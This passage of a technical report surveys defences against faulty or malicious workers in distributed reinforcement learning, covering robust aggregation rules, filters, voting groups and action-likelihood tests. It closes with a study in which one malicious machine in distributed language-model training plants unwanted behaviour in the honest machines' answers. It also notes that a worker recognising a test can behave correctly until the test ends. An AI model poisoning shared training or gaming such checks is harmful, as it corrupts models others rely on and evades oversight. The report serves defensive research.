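The 8 mm tolerance may explain the results for movement, although the paper doesn't discuss it. Suppose that near the object, the policy commands exactly the displacement needed to reach it. An arm with a 5 mm offset ends up 5 mm away, which still counts as a success, but an arm with a 15 mm offset misses. A shared policy could aim halfway between the two groups, which would leave every arm 7.5 mm off, with a margin of less than 3 mm in the other directions. When the offsets range from 0 to 25 mm, no single aim can bring every arm within 8 mm. This is only a rough account, because an arm can also succeed by touching the object from the side.

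By the same reasoning, the 15 mm sensing error should have been worse, because an error of 15 mm in two directions would make the arm stop about 21 mm from the object. But the error also shifted the inputs for the gripper's angles, of which the policy controls only the wrist rotation. If another angle normally stays constant, a constant shift in it reveals the sensing error, and the network can learn to correct for it. A movement error can't be detected from the current input alone, only by comparing the commanded movement with where the gripper went.

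When 25 of the 30 arms have the same offset, the five accurate arms are the minority. Training would look much the same if all 30 arms had been built with the offset and five had then had it removed by mistake. Whether an arm pulls the policy in the wrong direction depends on what the other arms do. The study has no run with a single arm, so it can't show whether the accurate arms would have done better alone.

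### When one policy can serve every worker

In federated reinforcement learning, workers improve a common policy without sharing their raw experience, and their environments often differ. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* observes that one policy can't be the best in each of several different environments. When the differences are mild, a shared policy performs only slightly worse. In one test, each worker's transition probabilities were a mixture of its own random ones and common ones. A shared policy trained by averaged Q-learning scored 35.42 in the common environment when all the workers were identical, and 33.29 when each worker's own probabilities made up 80% of the mixture.

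The same work compared shared training with independent training on CartPole with poles of different lengths and on running robots with legs of different lengths. The workers learned faster when they shared, so these groups succeeded by the worse-than-alone criterion. A longer pole changes how hard and how soon to push, but usually not which way. Reversed actions are a much more severe difference because the best action for one worker can be the worst for another.

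Even then, a compromise may lose little reward. Labbi and colleagues built a test with two types of worker and four actions. Two of the actions take the first type to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other two leave it where it is. For the second type, the actions have the opposite effects. Consider a simplified version that starts one move away from the rewarding state, with equal numbers of both types, no other rewards and the paper's discount factor of 0.95. A worker alone can earn 19. A shared policy that always picks the same action earns 19 for one type and nothing for the other, an average of 9.5. A policy that chooses at random at every step earns 18.1 for both, because a wrong action delays the reward by only one step. A policy with memory can try one action, switch if nothing happens, and earn 18.5 on average.

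Memory could help in Pong too. A network that receives only pictures can't detect whether its joystick is reversed. If it also received its recent actions, it could compare them with how the paddle moved and, in principle, learn to compensate after a move or two. A single policy could then play well on all 16 workers, because the same weights can produce different behaviour if the input shows which kind of worker the policy is controlling.

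Another solution is to give each worker a few parameters of its own. In *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, each worker keeps a short private vector as an extra input and shares all other weights. Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, use private output layers on top of shared ones. Their experiment resembles the thought experiment with the reversed worker. The workers train on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the same physics but different mappings from the policy's output to the robot's actions.

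The networks with private output layers did better than both a worker training alone and a single averaged network. Workers with different action mappings can therefore gain from sharing, as long as each keeps its own output layer. The shared layers also sped up later training in which only new output layers had to be learned.

*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) warns that a single shared policy can be a compromise that is poor for every worker. It proposes a common starting point that each worker adapts with a few gradient steps. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) argues for keeping a single policy, because private parts may need adapting before anyone can use the policy in a new environment. Faulty workers are another reason to be cautious about private parts. A private output layer could learn to undo a crossed cable so well that nobody would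 notice the fault, and the robot would then turn the wrong way once someone fixed the cable.

### Is it not just one bad worker?

Removing the faulty worker should restore learning, but this doesn't show that the failure belongs to that worker alone, because other changes would also work. If the swap is permanent and the chosen actions are recorded, one could keep the faulty worker and stop pooling, and all 16 workers would learn the task, each at its own pace. In a group of eight normal and eight reversed workers, removing either half would restore learning. Fixing the cable is still the right advice for a technician.

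The objection is stronger for a worker that reverses half its actions at random. In the two-action game, this worker can't learn even by itself, so its own failure isn't caused by the group. If the other workers fail, it is still because they share its updates.

In the simple theory, a small share of wrong actions only slows learning down, and by the estimate above, a group with one reversed worker in 16 should still be well ahead of a lone worker. Because the workers share weights, whatever one bad worker does to the policy, from a slight delay to a complete collapse, also affects the 15 others. A collapse also requires something that amplifies the fault, such as a threshold like the one in the five-move game, and whether Pong has one is still an open question.

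### A faulty teammate

When workers act together in one environment, one worker's wrong actions can make the whole group fail without corrupting what the others learn. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) treats this case as a game in which players are uncertain about one another. Suppose 16 robots carry a long beam and drop it if any of them turns the wrong way. If one robot's actions are reversed, the group fails every time, even if all 16 run a perfect policy and learning is switched off. If each robot carried its own beam under the same policy, the other 15 would succeed.

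Replacing the faulty teammate ends the damage at once if the others have not changed their policies. When workers train in separate copies of the environment, the reversed worker's influence stays in the weights after it leaves, and the 15 healthy workers keep playing badly until further training corrects them. Teammates can also learn to work around a robot that they can see turning the wrong way, but a healthy Pong worker cannot do this because it never sees the reversed worker's game.

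## Aggregation rules that discount faulty workers

A server that has all 16 workers' gradients before each update can replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that gives outlying gradients less influence. Researchers developed most of these rules for workers that send false vectors. But a worker that takes wrong actions sends a gradient computed from real play, which may closely resemble the other workers' gradients.

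### How one worker can set an average

Suppose n workers send the gradients $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and worker n is Byzantine. If it knows the other vectors and wants the average to equal some vector u, it sends

$$v_n = n\,u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} v_i.$$

The sum of all the vectors is then nu, so their average is u. For example, suppose four healthy workers send 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight of the network. These values sum to 1.2 and average 0.3. A faulty fifth worker can bring the overall average to −1 by sending −5 − 1.2 = −6.2.

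*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows that no update rule based on a linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Fixed unequal weights don't help, because the Byzantine worker can divide its message by its weight. The worker can also do damage without knowing the other vectors. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) notes that a single faulty machine can completely skew the average, and a message of −1,000,000 would do so whatever the others sent.

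### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Three common rules limit this influence. The five numbers in the example, sorted, are −6.2, 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The median is the middle one, 0.3. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and the highest and averages the other three, which gives 0.23.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, looks for the vector with the closest neighbours. In its original form, with n workers of which up to f may be Byzantine, it adds up the squared distances from each vector to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the smallest sum. With five workers and one possible fault, each number has two neighbours that count:

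| Number | Nearest two | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| −6.2 | 0 and 0.3 | 80.69 |
| 0 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.05 |

Krum returns 0.4. If the fifth worker sent −6,000 instead of −6.2, none of the three results would change. The median stays between 0.3 and 0.4 whatever the fifth worker sends.

A gradient has one entry for each of the network's weights, and the usual median and trimmed mean treat every entry separately. Fang and colleagues point out that a trimmed mean can remove outlying entries but can't throw out a whole update that looks malicious. Krum compares whole vectors, but it returns a single worker's gradient and so loses most of the noise reduction that comes from averaging 16.

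*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) states the guarantees of several rules in the same form. The squared distance between a rule's result and the average of the healthy workers' vectors is at most λ times the mean squared distance of those vectors from their average. With 15 healthy workers out of 16, the paper's formulas give λ = 6.4 for a variant of Krum, 4.6 for the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) and 0.46 for the trimmed mean. No rule can achieve a λ below 0.071 in this case. The guaranteed accuracy therefore depends on how much the healthy workers' vectors differ, and in reinforcement learning they differ a lot.

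### One update against a hundred

The two-action game from the section on the averaged gradient shows how much this matters for reversed actions. At p = 0.5, with the chosen action recorded, a healthy worker's samples average +0.25 and a reversed worker's average −0.25. If noisy rewards give a single sample a standard deviation of 1, the average of five independent samples has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

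In any one update, the gradients from healthy workers and the reversed worker overlap heavily. If the errors follow a bell curve, a healthy worker's gradient is negative 29% of the time, so about four of the 15 healthy workers point the wrong way in a typical update. The reversed worker sends the lowest of the 16 gradients in only about three updates out of ten, so a trimmed mean that drops the lowest gradient drops a healthy worker's gradient in the other seven.

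The median does little better. The reversed worker lowers the expected plain average from 0.25 to 0.219, an error of about 0.03. The median would be about 0.223, but the random error of the update rises from 0.11 to about 0.14. The worst-case guarantees allow much larger errors than the reversed worker causes when the server does nothing. For the trimmed mean, λ = 0.46 allows an error of about 0.30, and even the best possible rule could only guarantee 0.12.

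These rules are more useful against a reversed worker whose gradient is unusually long, as in the five-move game. Such gradients are one possible cause of the Atari collapse. The rules do little about a reversed worker whose gradients have ordinary lengths.

Averaging over 100 updates makes faulty workers much easier to identify. Each worker's average then has a standard deviation of 0.045, so the healthy average of +0.25 and the faulty average of −0.25 lie about 11 standard deviations apart. This assumes that errors in different updates are independent and that the policy barely changes over those updates, which is plausible for 100 updates out of 125,000. An intermittent fault takes much longer to detect. A worker that reverses 10% of its actions averages +0.20, and separating it from the healthy workers equally well would take 10,000 updates, during which the policy may change substantially.

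A rule that looks only at the current update never collects this evidence, however long training lasts. It repeats the same weak test at every update and forgets the answer. One way to add memory is momentum, a running average that each worker keeps of its own gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t.$$

In the example, the healthy and reversed averages settle about 5 standard deviations apart with β = 0.9 and about 16 apart with β = 0.99. But a larger β also makes the average depend more on older policies.

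*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) recommends combining worker momentum with centered clipping. The server starts from a reference vector, such as its previous update, and computes how each worker's vector differs from it. It shortens any difference longer than a fixed length τ to that length, then adds the average difference to the reference. In the paper's supervised learning tests, the combination gave higher accuracy than the other rules under various attacks.

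Clipping limits a faulty worker's influence but doesn't remove it. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* gives a simple example in which every healthy worker sends 0 and every Byzantine worker sends τ/2, where τ is the clipping threshold. The server clips nothing, so its result is wrong even though the healthy workers all agree. With one Byzantine worker in 16, the error is τ/32.

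Memory also helps only if the fault stays with the same worker. If a randomly chosen worker were reversed in each update, every worker's long-run average would be 0.219 and none would stand out. Jordan and colleagues allow the set of faulty workers to change every round, and they conclude that remembering past messages doesn't help identify them. Fan and colleagues assume that the server cannot track any worker's history. These assumptions make their guarantees more general, but they exclude a worker's history, which is the best evidence of a lasting fault such as a crossed cable.

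### The FedPG-BR filter

Fan and colleagues call their algorithm Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience (FedPG-BR). In each round, every worker plays B complete episodes with the current policy and sends the average gradient. The algorithm then filters these gradients using a threshold distance. It assumes that the gradient from any single episode lies within a fixed distance σ of the true policy gradient, so two healthy workers' gradients can never be more than 2σ apart.

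1. The server lists every gradient that lies within the threshold of more than half of all the gradients.
2. It averages the listed gradients and takes the listed gradient closest to this average as a reference.
3. It keeps every gradient within the threshold of the reference and averages those.

The first test uses a narrow threshold, $2\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$ with $V = 2\log(2K/\delta)$, where K is the number of workers and δ is the accepted probability that the healthy gradients spread more widely than this. The threshold narrows as B grows, because averages over more episodes lie closer together. If too few gradients pass, given the assumed share α of Byzantine workers, the server repeats the steps with the threshold 2σ. Every healthy gradient passes this second test as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. A faulty gradient can pass only if it lies within 3σ of the true gradient.

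The server next takes several small steps from the one filtered gradient μ. Before each step it plays b episodes itself with the latest policy $\theta_n$ and computes

$$v_n = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j|\theta_n) - \omega_j\, g(\tau_j|\theta_0)\Big] + \mu,$$

where $g(\tau_j|\theta)$ is the gradient from episode $\tau_j$, $\theta_0$ is the policy at the start of the round, and $\omega_j$ is an importance weight that corrects for having played the episode with $\theta_n$. The bracket updates μ for the change in the policy since the round began. A lucky episode affects both gradients in the bracket in much the same way, so most of the luck cancels. This is the algorithm's variance reduction, and it requires the server to have its own fault-free copy of the task.

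Fan and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the policy gradient falls to ε after each worker has played a number of episodes of the order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3} K^{2/3}} + \frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\epsilon^{5/3}}.$$

The first term falls as more workers join, but the second, which comes from the faulty workers, falls only if their share does. Without the unknown constants, the second term adds about 16% to the first when one worker in 16 is faulty, and 93% when three in ten are. The constants may make the second term relatively larger than this, since in the explicit error bound behind the formula, the term for faulty workers is about 12 times the term for ordinary noise, even with only one faulty worker in 16.

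A small gradient also doesn't mean the policy is good. In the five-move game, a policy that nearly always loses would satisfy the guarantee, because the healthy workers' gradient is almost zero for that policy too.

The experimental results were more encouraging than the constants. With 3 of 10 workers faulty again, FedPG-BR did about as well on HalfCheetah as it did with ten healthy workers, and much better than one worker alone, under each of the three faults that had made plain averaging fail. The experiments on CartPole and LunarLander led to the same conclusions. FedPG-BR did only slightly worse when the three faulty workers knew the filter and coordinated their messages to pass it. The filter is probably the main reason for these results, because SVRPG, which also reduces variance but has no defense against faulty workers, still failed.

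A filter that works against random actions may still miss a reversed worker in A2C, where each worker contributes only 5 steps per update. In the two-action example, the two kinds of worker differ by 0.5 on average. σ has to cover every sample's error, not just the typical one, so suppose it is 3 and δ is 1%. The narrow threshold then falls to 0.5 only when each worker averages about 2,300 samples per update. With fewer samples, the filter would usually let the reversed worker through.

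Fang and colleagues later found a stronger attack on the filter. The attacker crafts messages that turn the direction of the aggregated update as far as possible, which a worker that only takes wrong actions could not do. With 9 of 30 workers malicious, FedPG-BR's return on CartPole fell from 500 to 101.4. They ran the filter with δ = 0.6, whereas the theorem requires δ to be at most 1/(5KB), or 1/2,400 for their 30 workers and 16 episodes. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that a practical setting can fail to meet the theorem's condition.

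### Training without a trusted server

FedPG-BR fails if the server is faulty. Jordan and colleagues removed the server in an algorithm called DecByzPG. Every worker keeps its own copy of the policy and sends its gradients to all the others. Each worker then applies a robust aggregation rule to the gradients it receives and updates its copy.

A Byzantine worker can now send different gradients to different workers, so the healthy copies may drift apart. The workers therefore exchange their updated weights over several rounds. Each round at least halves the largest difference between the healthy copies that the guarantee covers, so at most about a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds.

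Without a trusted server, the guarantee holds only if fewer than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, compared with half for the version with a server. However, it assumes only that the variance is bounded, as ordinary policy gradient theory does, and doesn't need the hard limit σ on every episode's error. If the share of faulty workers stays fixed, the number of episodes per worker in the guarantee grows with the required accuracy as fast as it does for one worker using the basic policy gradient, so the theory shows little benefit from joining.

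In the experiments, 3 of 13 workers were faulty, the most that the guarantee allows. DecByzPG still did nearly as well as undefended training without faults, and it learned faster than a single worker. Without a defense, random actions broke training on LunarLander but had almost no effect on CartPole, where Fan and colleagues had found that they prevented convergence. The two studies used different algorithms, and the share of faulty workers was 23% in this study and 30% in Fan and colleagues' study. Either difference might explain the conflicting CartPole results.

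### Groups that train separately and vote

The filters described above reduce the influence of faulty gradients on a shared update. Fang and colleagues instead limit how many policies a faulty worker can affect. They divide the workers into fixed groups, and each group trains its own policy with its own aggregation rule. After training, all the policies receive the same state and vote on the action. If actions are continuous, the system takes the geometric median of the proposed actions.

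A faulty worker can change at most one group's vote. If x votes go to the winning action and y to the runner-up, the result is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{x-y}{2} \right\rfloor$$

faulty workers, or sometimes one fewer, depending on how the system breaks ties. With five groups that would all vote the same way without faults, two faulty workers cannot change the result. With a vote of three to two, even one could.

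This approach can limit the damage from reversed actions without identifying the faulty gradients. With 16 workers in five groups, one worker that reverses its actions can ruin only one policy, even if its gradients look ordinary. But each policy learns from the experience of only three or four workers instead of 16. The theorem also guarantees only the action that the groups would have chosen without the fault, which may be a bad one if the groups are too small to learn well.

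Fang and colleagues tested 30 workers, 9 of which took random actions. On Inverted Pendulum, a balancing task with continuous commands and a maximum return of 1,000, using a trimmed mean over all 30 workers gave a return of 152.7. Dividing the workers into five groups and using a trimmed mean within each gave a return of 1,000.

The voting theorem cannot explain this success, because with five groups it covers at most two faulty workers, and here there were nine, almost two per group. The aggregation rule inside each group must have contributed. When the groups used the plain average, the system remained vulnerable to attacks. Even with a robust rule, the system is not safe against every attack. In the LunarLander timing experiment by Zheng and Chen, interference in selected states lowered a five-group system's score by well over 100 points.

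### Healthy workers that look faulty

The main objection to filtering is that a healthy worker can also produce an unusual gradient. A delivery robot on ice will have different experience from 15 robots on dry roads, and a filter may discard the experience that the shared policy lacks. Fan and colleagues assume that all healthy workers face the same task, and list this as a limitation.

Rare rewards cause the same problem even when the tasks are identical. In the one-step game at p = 0.05, with one play per worker in each update, the reversed worker's contribution is always the lowest, so a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end removes it. But the trimmed mean also drops a healthy worker's rare success whenever there is one, so the expected update falls from 0.042 under the plain average to 0.016. The median is nearly always 0.0025, the contribution of a healthy worker that misses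 the reward. Both rules therefore make training slower than the plain average, which includes the reversed worker.

Larger batches would help here, because every healthy worker would then find some rewards. They would not help the robot on ice, which will always differ from the other workers. An aggregation rule with a long memory would be more likely to mistake this robot for a faulty one.

Fang and colleagues reply that their voting theorems still hold if some honest workers behave like malicious ones, as long as those workers and the malicious ones together stay within the limit. They tested workers whose rewards differed by random noise, and the grouped system still withstood all the attacks. This was a mild test, since noise around the same reward doesn't change which action is best.

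Larger differences impose a limit that no algorithm can overcome. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, consider agents that act together in one environment but receive different rewards. The agents try to work out a given policy's value under the normal agents' average reward, but Byzantine agents may send false messages.

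In the proof, four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. The first agent is Byzantine in one case and the fourth in another, but the Byzantine agent follows the protocol both times. The second and third agents therefore receive the same messages in both cases and must reach the same answer. Since the correct average over the other three agents is 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, that answer must be wrong in at least one of them.

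Hairi and colleagues also prove that, with up to f Byzantine agents, no algorithm can guarantee that more than N − f of the N normal agents influence the result, so some normal agents must sometimes be ignored. If all the normal agents had the same rewards, the two averages in the proof would be equal and this problem would not arise.

Another approach is to judge messages by where they came from instead of how unusual they are. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, do this for agents that exchange estimates of each action's long-term cost over a network where up to F communication links may be corrupted in each round. Every agent sends its estimate to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. An agent accepts an estimate only if at least 3F + 1 identical copies arrive.

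That number exceeds 3F, the largest possible number of false copies. Each corrupted link can give false estimates to the agents at both ends, so up to 2F agents may pass on a false estimate, and F more copies may be corrupted on the way. Any two agents in the network must also share either no neighbours or at least 6F + 1, counting themselves.

In a simulation with ten agents and one corrupted link per round, this method found the best pair of robots for all six tasks, while a method that discards extreme values chose the wrong pair for four of them. Counting copies of an estimate preserves honest values even when they are unusual, but it only confirms what the sender sent. If a crossed cable had given the sender a wrong estimate, all the copies would agree and the other agents would accept it.

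### Which guarantees cover wrong actions

A guarantee against arbitrary messages also covers wrong actions, because the server receives some vector from a worker whatever the worker did in its game. Methods that protect only the communication do not cover wrong actions, because they assume that workers behave correctly.

| Method | Faults that the guarantee allows | Does it cover wrong actions? |
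|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR (Fan and colleagues) | Any gradients from under half the workers | Yes, if healthy workers share one task and their noise is bounded |
| DecByzPG (Jordan and colleagues) | Any messages from under a quarter of the workers | Yes, if healthy workers share one task |
| Grouped policies (Fang and colleagues) | Any behaviour by fewer workers than could change the vote | Yes, for the action in each state |
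| Trimmed mean for policy evaluation (Hairi and colleagues) | False messages from up to f of at least 3f + 1 agents | No, agents must act and observe correctly |
| Two-hop validation (Lee and Panagou) | Corruption of up to F links per round | No, every agent must follow the protocol |

None of the experiments with the first three methods used reversed actions. Their tests of wrong actions all used random ones.

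The first two guarantees also don't extend to A2C as it stands, because they apply to policy gradients computed from real returns, without a learned critic. In A2C, a reversed worker can also mislead the 15 healthy workers through the shared critic, as in the Pong example with the paddle near the edge of the screen. The healthy workers' gradients would then be wrong in similar ways, so a median or a filter wouldn't remove the error. A server that rejects a worker's gradient would also have to keep that worker's samples out of the critic's training.

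## Checking whether a worker followed the policy

A server that receives experience can compare each recorded action with the policy that should have chosen it. Gradient filters do not make this comparison, although a reversed worker's record may contain many actions that the policy rarely takes.

### The likelihood test

The simplest test adds up how probable the shared policy made each action in a worker's record. For N recorded steps, the score is the log-likelihood

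$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_n|s_n).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

Suppose the policy gives one action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 in every state. A healthy worker averages 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.33 nats per step. A reversed worker that truthfully records its executed actions takes the improbable action nine times in ten, so it averages 0.1 ln 0.9 + 0.9 ln 0.1, or −2.08. The gap is 1.76 nats per step and about 8.8 nats over the five steps between two updates. For any probability p of the first action, the gap per step is

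$$(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

(This result and the worked numbers below without a named source are new calculations.)

The server could flag a worker if at least three of its five actions are the improbable one. This rule catches the reversed worker in 99.1% of updates and wrongly flags a healthy one in 0.9%. With 15 healthy workers, about one update in eight would contain a false alarm. If the server instead waits for four updates and flags a worker when at least 10 of its 20 actions are improbable, the chance of wrongly flagging a healthy worker falls to about 7 in a million. That is about three false alarms over a run of 125,000 updates.

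Other faults leave different scores when the record holds the executed action:

| Worker | Average score per step |
|---|---|
| Healthy | −0.33 |
| Reverses every action | −2.08 |
| Reverses one action in ten | −0.50 |
| Picks either action at random | −1.20 |
| Stuck on the less probable action | −2.30 |
| Stuck on the more probable action | −0.11 |

The last worker scores higher than a healthy one because it never tries the improbable action, so a server that looks only for low scores would miss it. The worker that reverses one action in ten takes longer to find. The gap between its score and a healthy worker's reaches five standard deviations of the healthy score after about 350 steps, or 70 updates.

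Healthy workers also score differently if they visit different states. In states where the policy is split evenly between two actions, a healthy worker averages −0.69. The server can correct for this by subtracting the expected score, $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\ln\pi_\theta(a|s)$, for each state the worker visited. Every healthy worker then averages zero, whichever states it visits. A delivery robot on ice, which a gradient filter might reject, passes the test as long as it takes the actions the policy chose.

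The test adds almost no computation, since the server already computes the action probabilities for the gradient. It can wrongly flag workers that depart from the policy for a good reason, such as a car whose safety controller rightly brakes, or a worker that adds exploration noise by design. It would also flag a worker running badly outdated weights, which is useful to detect even though the worker's motors are fine.

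### Where the test is blind

The gap is zero at p = 0.5, because swapping two equally probable actions does not change how often each one occurs. This is a problem in Pong, where the run with one permanently reversed worker failed from the start, when the policy probably still gave the two actions nearly equal probabilities. The server can detect the reversal from a slight preference if it observes enough steps. With probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, the reversed worker's action frequencies differ from the expected ones by five standard deviations after about 3,900 steps. That is 780 updates, less than 1% of the Atari run, but the damage may already have begun by then.

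If the record holds the chosen action instead of the executed one, the test can't detect wrong actions at any stage of training. The policy did choose every action in the record, so all six workers in the table average −0.33, and more data doesn't help. This is also the kind of record that lets a reversed worker push the policy the wrong way in the two-action game. A malicious worker could produce such a record deliberately by executing one action and reporting another.

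### Checking what happened next

If a worker records the action its policy chose, even when it takes a different one, the server can detect the fault only from the outcomes. It could start with the workers' returns. Suppose healthy workers win half their points in Pong and a worker that reverses its actions wins one in ten. The difference reaches five standard deviations after about 39 points. If a point takes 50 steps, the server would have to wait for about 400 updates.

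Comparing workers' returns requires no extra interaction with the environment, but like the likelihood test, it fails while the policy still assigns similar probabilities to different actions. Later in training, it can wrongly flag any worker with a harder task, such as the robot on ice.

State transitions give faster evidence. When the recorded action is RIGHT, the paddles of a healthy worker and a reversed worker move in opposite directions, even if the policy has learned nothing. Suppose delays and other disturbances make the paddle move the wrong way after 5% of a healthy worker's commands, and after 95% of a reversed worker's. Each recorded RIGHT or LEFT then provides, on average, 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.7 nats, of evidence for telling the two workers apart. An untrained policy with six equally probable actions chooses RIGHT or LEFT a third of the time, so five steps provide about 4.4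 nats on average.

If a worker records a different action from the one it executed, the next state will tend not to fit the record. If it records the executed action but the policy chose another, the recorded action will tend to have a low probability under the policy. One of the two tests should therefore eventually detect a repeated reversal, provided that the worker reports its states truthfully, the swapped actions have different effects, and the policy does not give them equal probabilities.

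The transition test is harder to run because the server needs a model of what normally follows each action. In Pong, a short program that finds the paddle in the picture may be enough. For a robot with a camera, the server would probably have to train another network to predict the next state. If it trains that network on the workers' own records, most of the workers must be healthy. The robot on ice passed the likelihood test but fails this one, because it keeps sliding after it brakes. A robot with an unusually heavy load might fail too. A worker with an upside-down camera would also fail but, unlike the other two, it needs a repair.

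In a group of eight normal and eight reversed workers, comparing workers shows only that the two halves behave differently. A test task can show which half is wrong. The server puts each worker in a standard starting position, orders five steps to the right, and checks where the paddle ends up. Because the correct result is known in advance, the test doesn't require a majority of normal workers.

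Workers do not train during test steps. Five test steps after every 99 normal updates would use 1% of all play, but returning a robot to its starting position could take much longer than the test. A worker that reverses 10% of its actions at random would make no mistakes in 59% of these five-step tests. A robot on a slope or with a worn but usable motor may fail the test even though its experience would be useful for training. A malicious worker that recognises the test can take the correct actions until the test ends.

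### Hidden overwrites in a team

Good behaviour in the past also limits what a learner can know when agents act together in one environment. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which some agents may replace their planned actions just before execution. The learner observes the state, the team's planned actions, the reward and the next state. It does not observe the replacement or the team's executed action, and it does not know which agents are faulty. In this report's terms, the record holds the chosen actions.

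Their impossibility result uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1, with a single decision per episode. The second agent is Byzantine, and the learner may even know this. The two cases differ only in their reward rule:

| | The team earns 1 if | The first agent's safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | The first agent picks 0 or the second executes 0 | 0 |
| Case B | The first agent picks 1 or the second executes 0 | 1 |

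The Byzantine agent executes 0 throughout learning. The team earns a reward of 1 in every episode of both cases, whatever the first agent picks, so the records are identical. If the Byzantine agent ever executes 1 instead, the team earns its reward only if the first agent has made the safe choice, and no algorithm can tell from the records which choice is safe.

An algorithm that picks 0 with probability q is safe with probability q in case A and 1 − q in case B. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one case the algorithm's guaranteed reward is, on average, at least half a point per episode below the best possible. Running more episodes does not reduce this shortfall, even though the team has never lost a reward.

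The records lack evidence of what the Byzantine agent could have done, rather than of who it is. If the agent took the most harmful actions it could in every episode, the records would contain that evidence. For this case, Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose average shortfall tends to zero without ever identifying the faulty agents. One of its steps is a difficult optimisation, and they do not give an efficient method for solving it.

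The theorem concerns teams acting jointly. When workers instead play separate copies of Pong, data from 15 healthy workers show what RIGHT and LEFT normally do, so a reversal in the sixteenth copy leaves evidence the server can use. Even then, a clean record doesn't prove that a worker will never start reversing its actions.

### Ranking suspect traffic lights

In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tested whether a detector program can identify faulty agents from their behaviour. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction in a simulated street grid, so the agents are again a team in one environment. Murimi trained the agents without faults, then made 10%, 20% or 30% of them faulty at evaluation and told the detector the percentage.

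The detector sorts the controllers' observations into eight kinds of traffic situation. It then builds a graph for each controller, showing which action the controller takes in each situation and which situation and action come next. From this graph it computes measures such as the number of different situation-action pairs and how predictably one follows another. It adds simpler statistics, including the controller's rewards and how often it repeats its most common action. One version also uses the probabilities with which controllers exchange information. An anomaly detection algorithm then ranks the controllers by how much they differ from the rest.

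The table gives the AUC for this combined version, averaged over the three percentages of faulty controllers. AUC is the probability that a randomly picked faulty controller ranks as more suspicious than a randomly picked healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Fault | 25 controllers | 100 controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same light phase | 0.592 | 0.905 |
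| Several faulty controllers aim for the same phase | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| Inverted readings of the queues | 0.636 | 0.571 |
| Random noise in the readings | 0.488 | 0.541 |
| Average | 0.581 | 0.727 |

The best single result was 0.982, for both of the faults in which controllers take wrong actions (the first two in the table), with 100 controllers of which 10% were faulty. Even in these cases, the detector was given the number of faulty controllers, which would not be available in a real city. It flagged 10 controllers, and on average between seven and eight of them were faulty. On the smaller grid, the average of 0.581 is not much better than guessing.

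Ranking the controllers by reward scored exactly 0.500 in every condition. Murimi notes that a low reward at one junction may come from congestion that started elsewhere. This problem doesn't arise when workers train in separate copies of the environment. A detector would also score exactly 0.500 every time if all controllers received the same reward, so this result may be weak evidence about how well comparing individual returns works.

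Murimi did not test reversed actions, and the graph measures may be poorly suited to detecting them. Swapping two actions everywhere only exchanges two labels in the controller's graph, so the number of pairs and the predictability stay the same. Only the resulting change in traffic could reveal the swap. A worker stuck on one action is easier to notice because its graph shrinks.

Cutting off communication with the flagged controllers did not reliably help either. In one of the tests with noisy readings, it made matters significantly worse.

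### Language models trained on many machines

A language model can be trained much like a Pong policy. The state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model generates several answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets this advantage.

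Generating the answers is easy to divide among machines because they only have to exchange text, but a faulty or malicious machine can submit tokens that the shared policy would not have chosen. Training uses the submitted text as the action, so the record holds the executed action and the likelihood test applies. Transition tests add nothing here, since the next state is always the old text plus the new token.

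Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2026), in *Hail to the Thief*, measured the harm in a group of three honest machines and one malicious one. They tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour on mathematics and programming tasks. In three of the tests, the unwanted content appeared in the honest machines' own answers. One kind appeared in nearly 100% of those answers within about 40 rounds of training, and the least successful kind appeared in more than half. In the fourth test, the honest machines' answers became more than twice as long. The malicious answers still earned high rewards, so the reward would not have shown a collapse like the one in Pong.

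When each machine answered its own questions, reducing the share of malicious machines hardly reduced the harm in the test. A very small malicious share had no effect in the arrangement where all machines answered the same questions and every malicious answer competed with honest answers in the same group.

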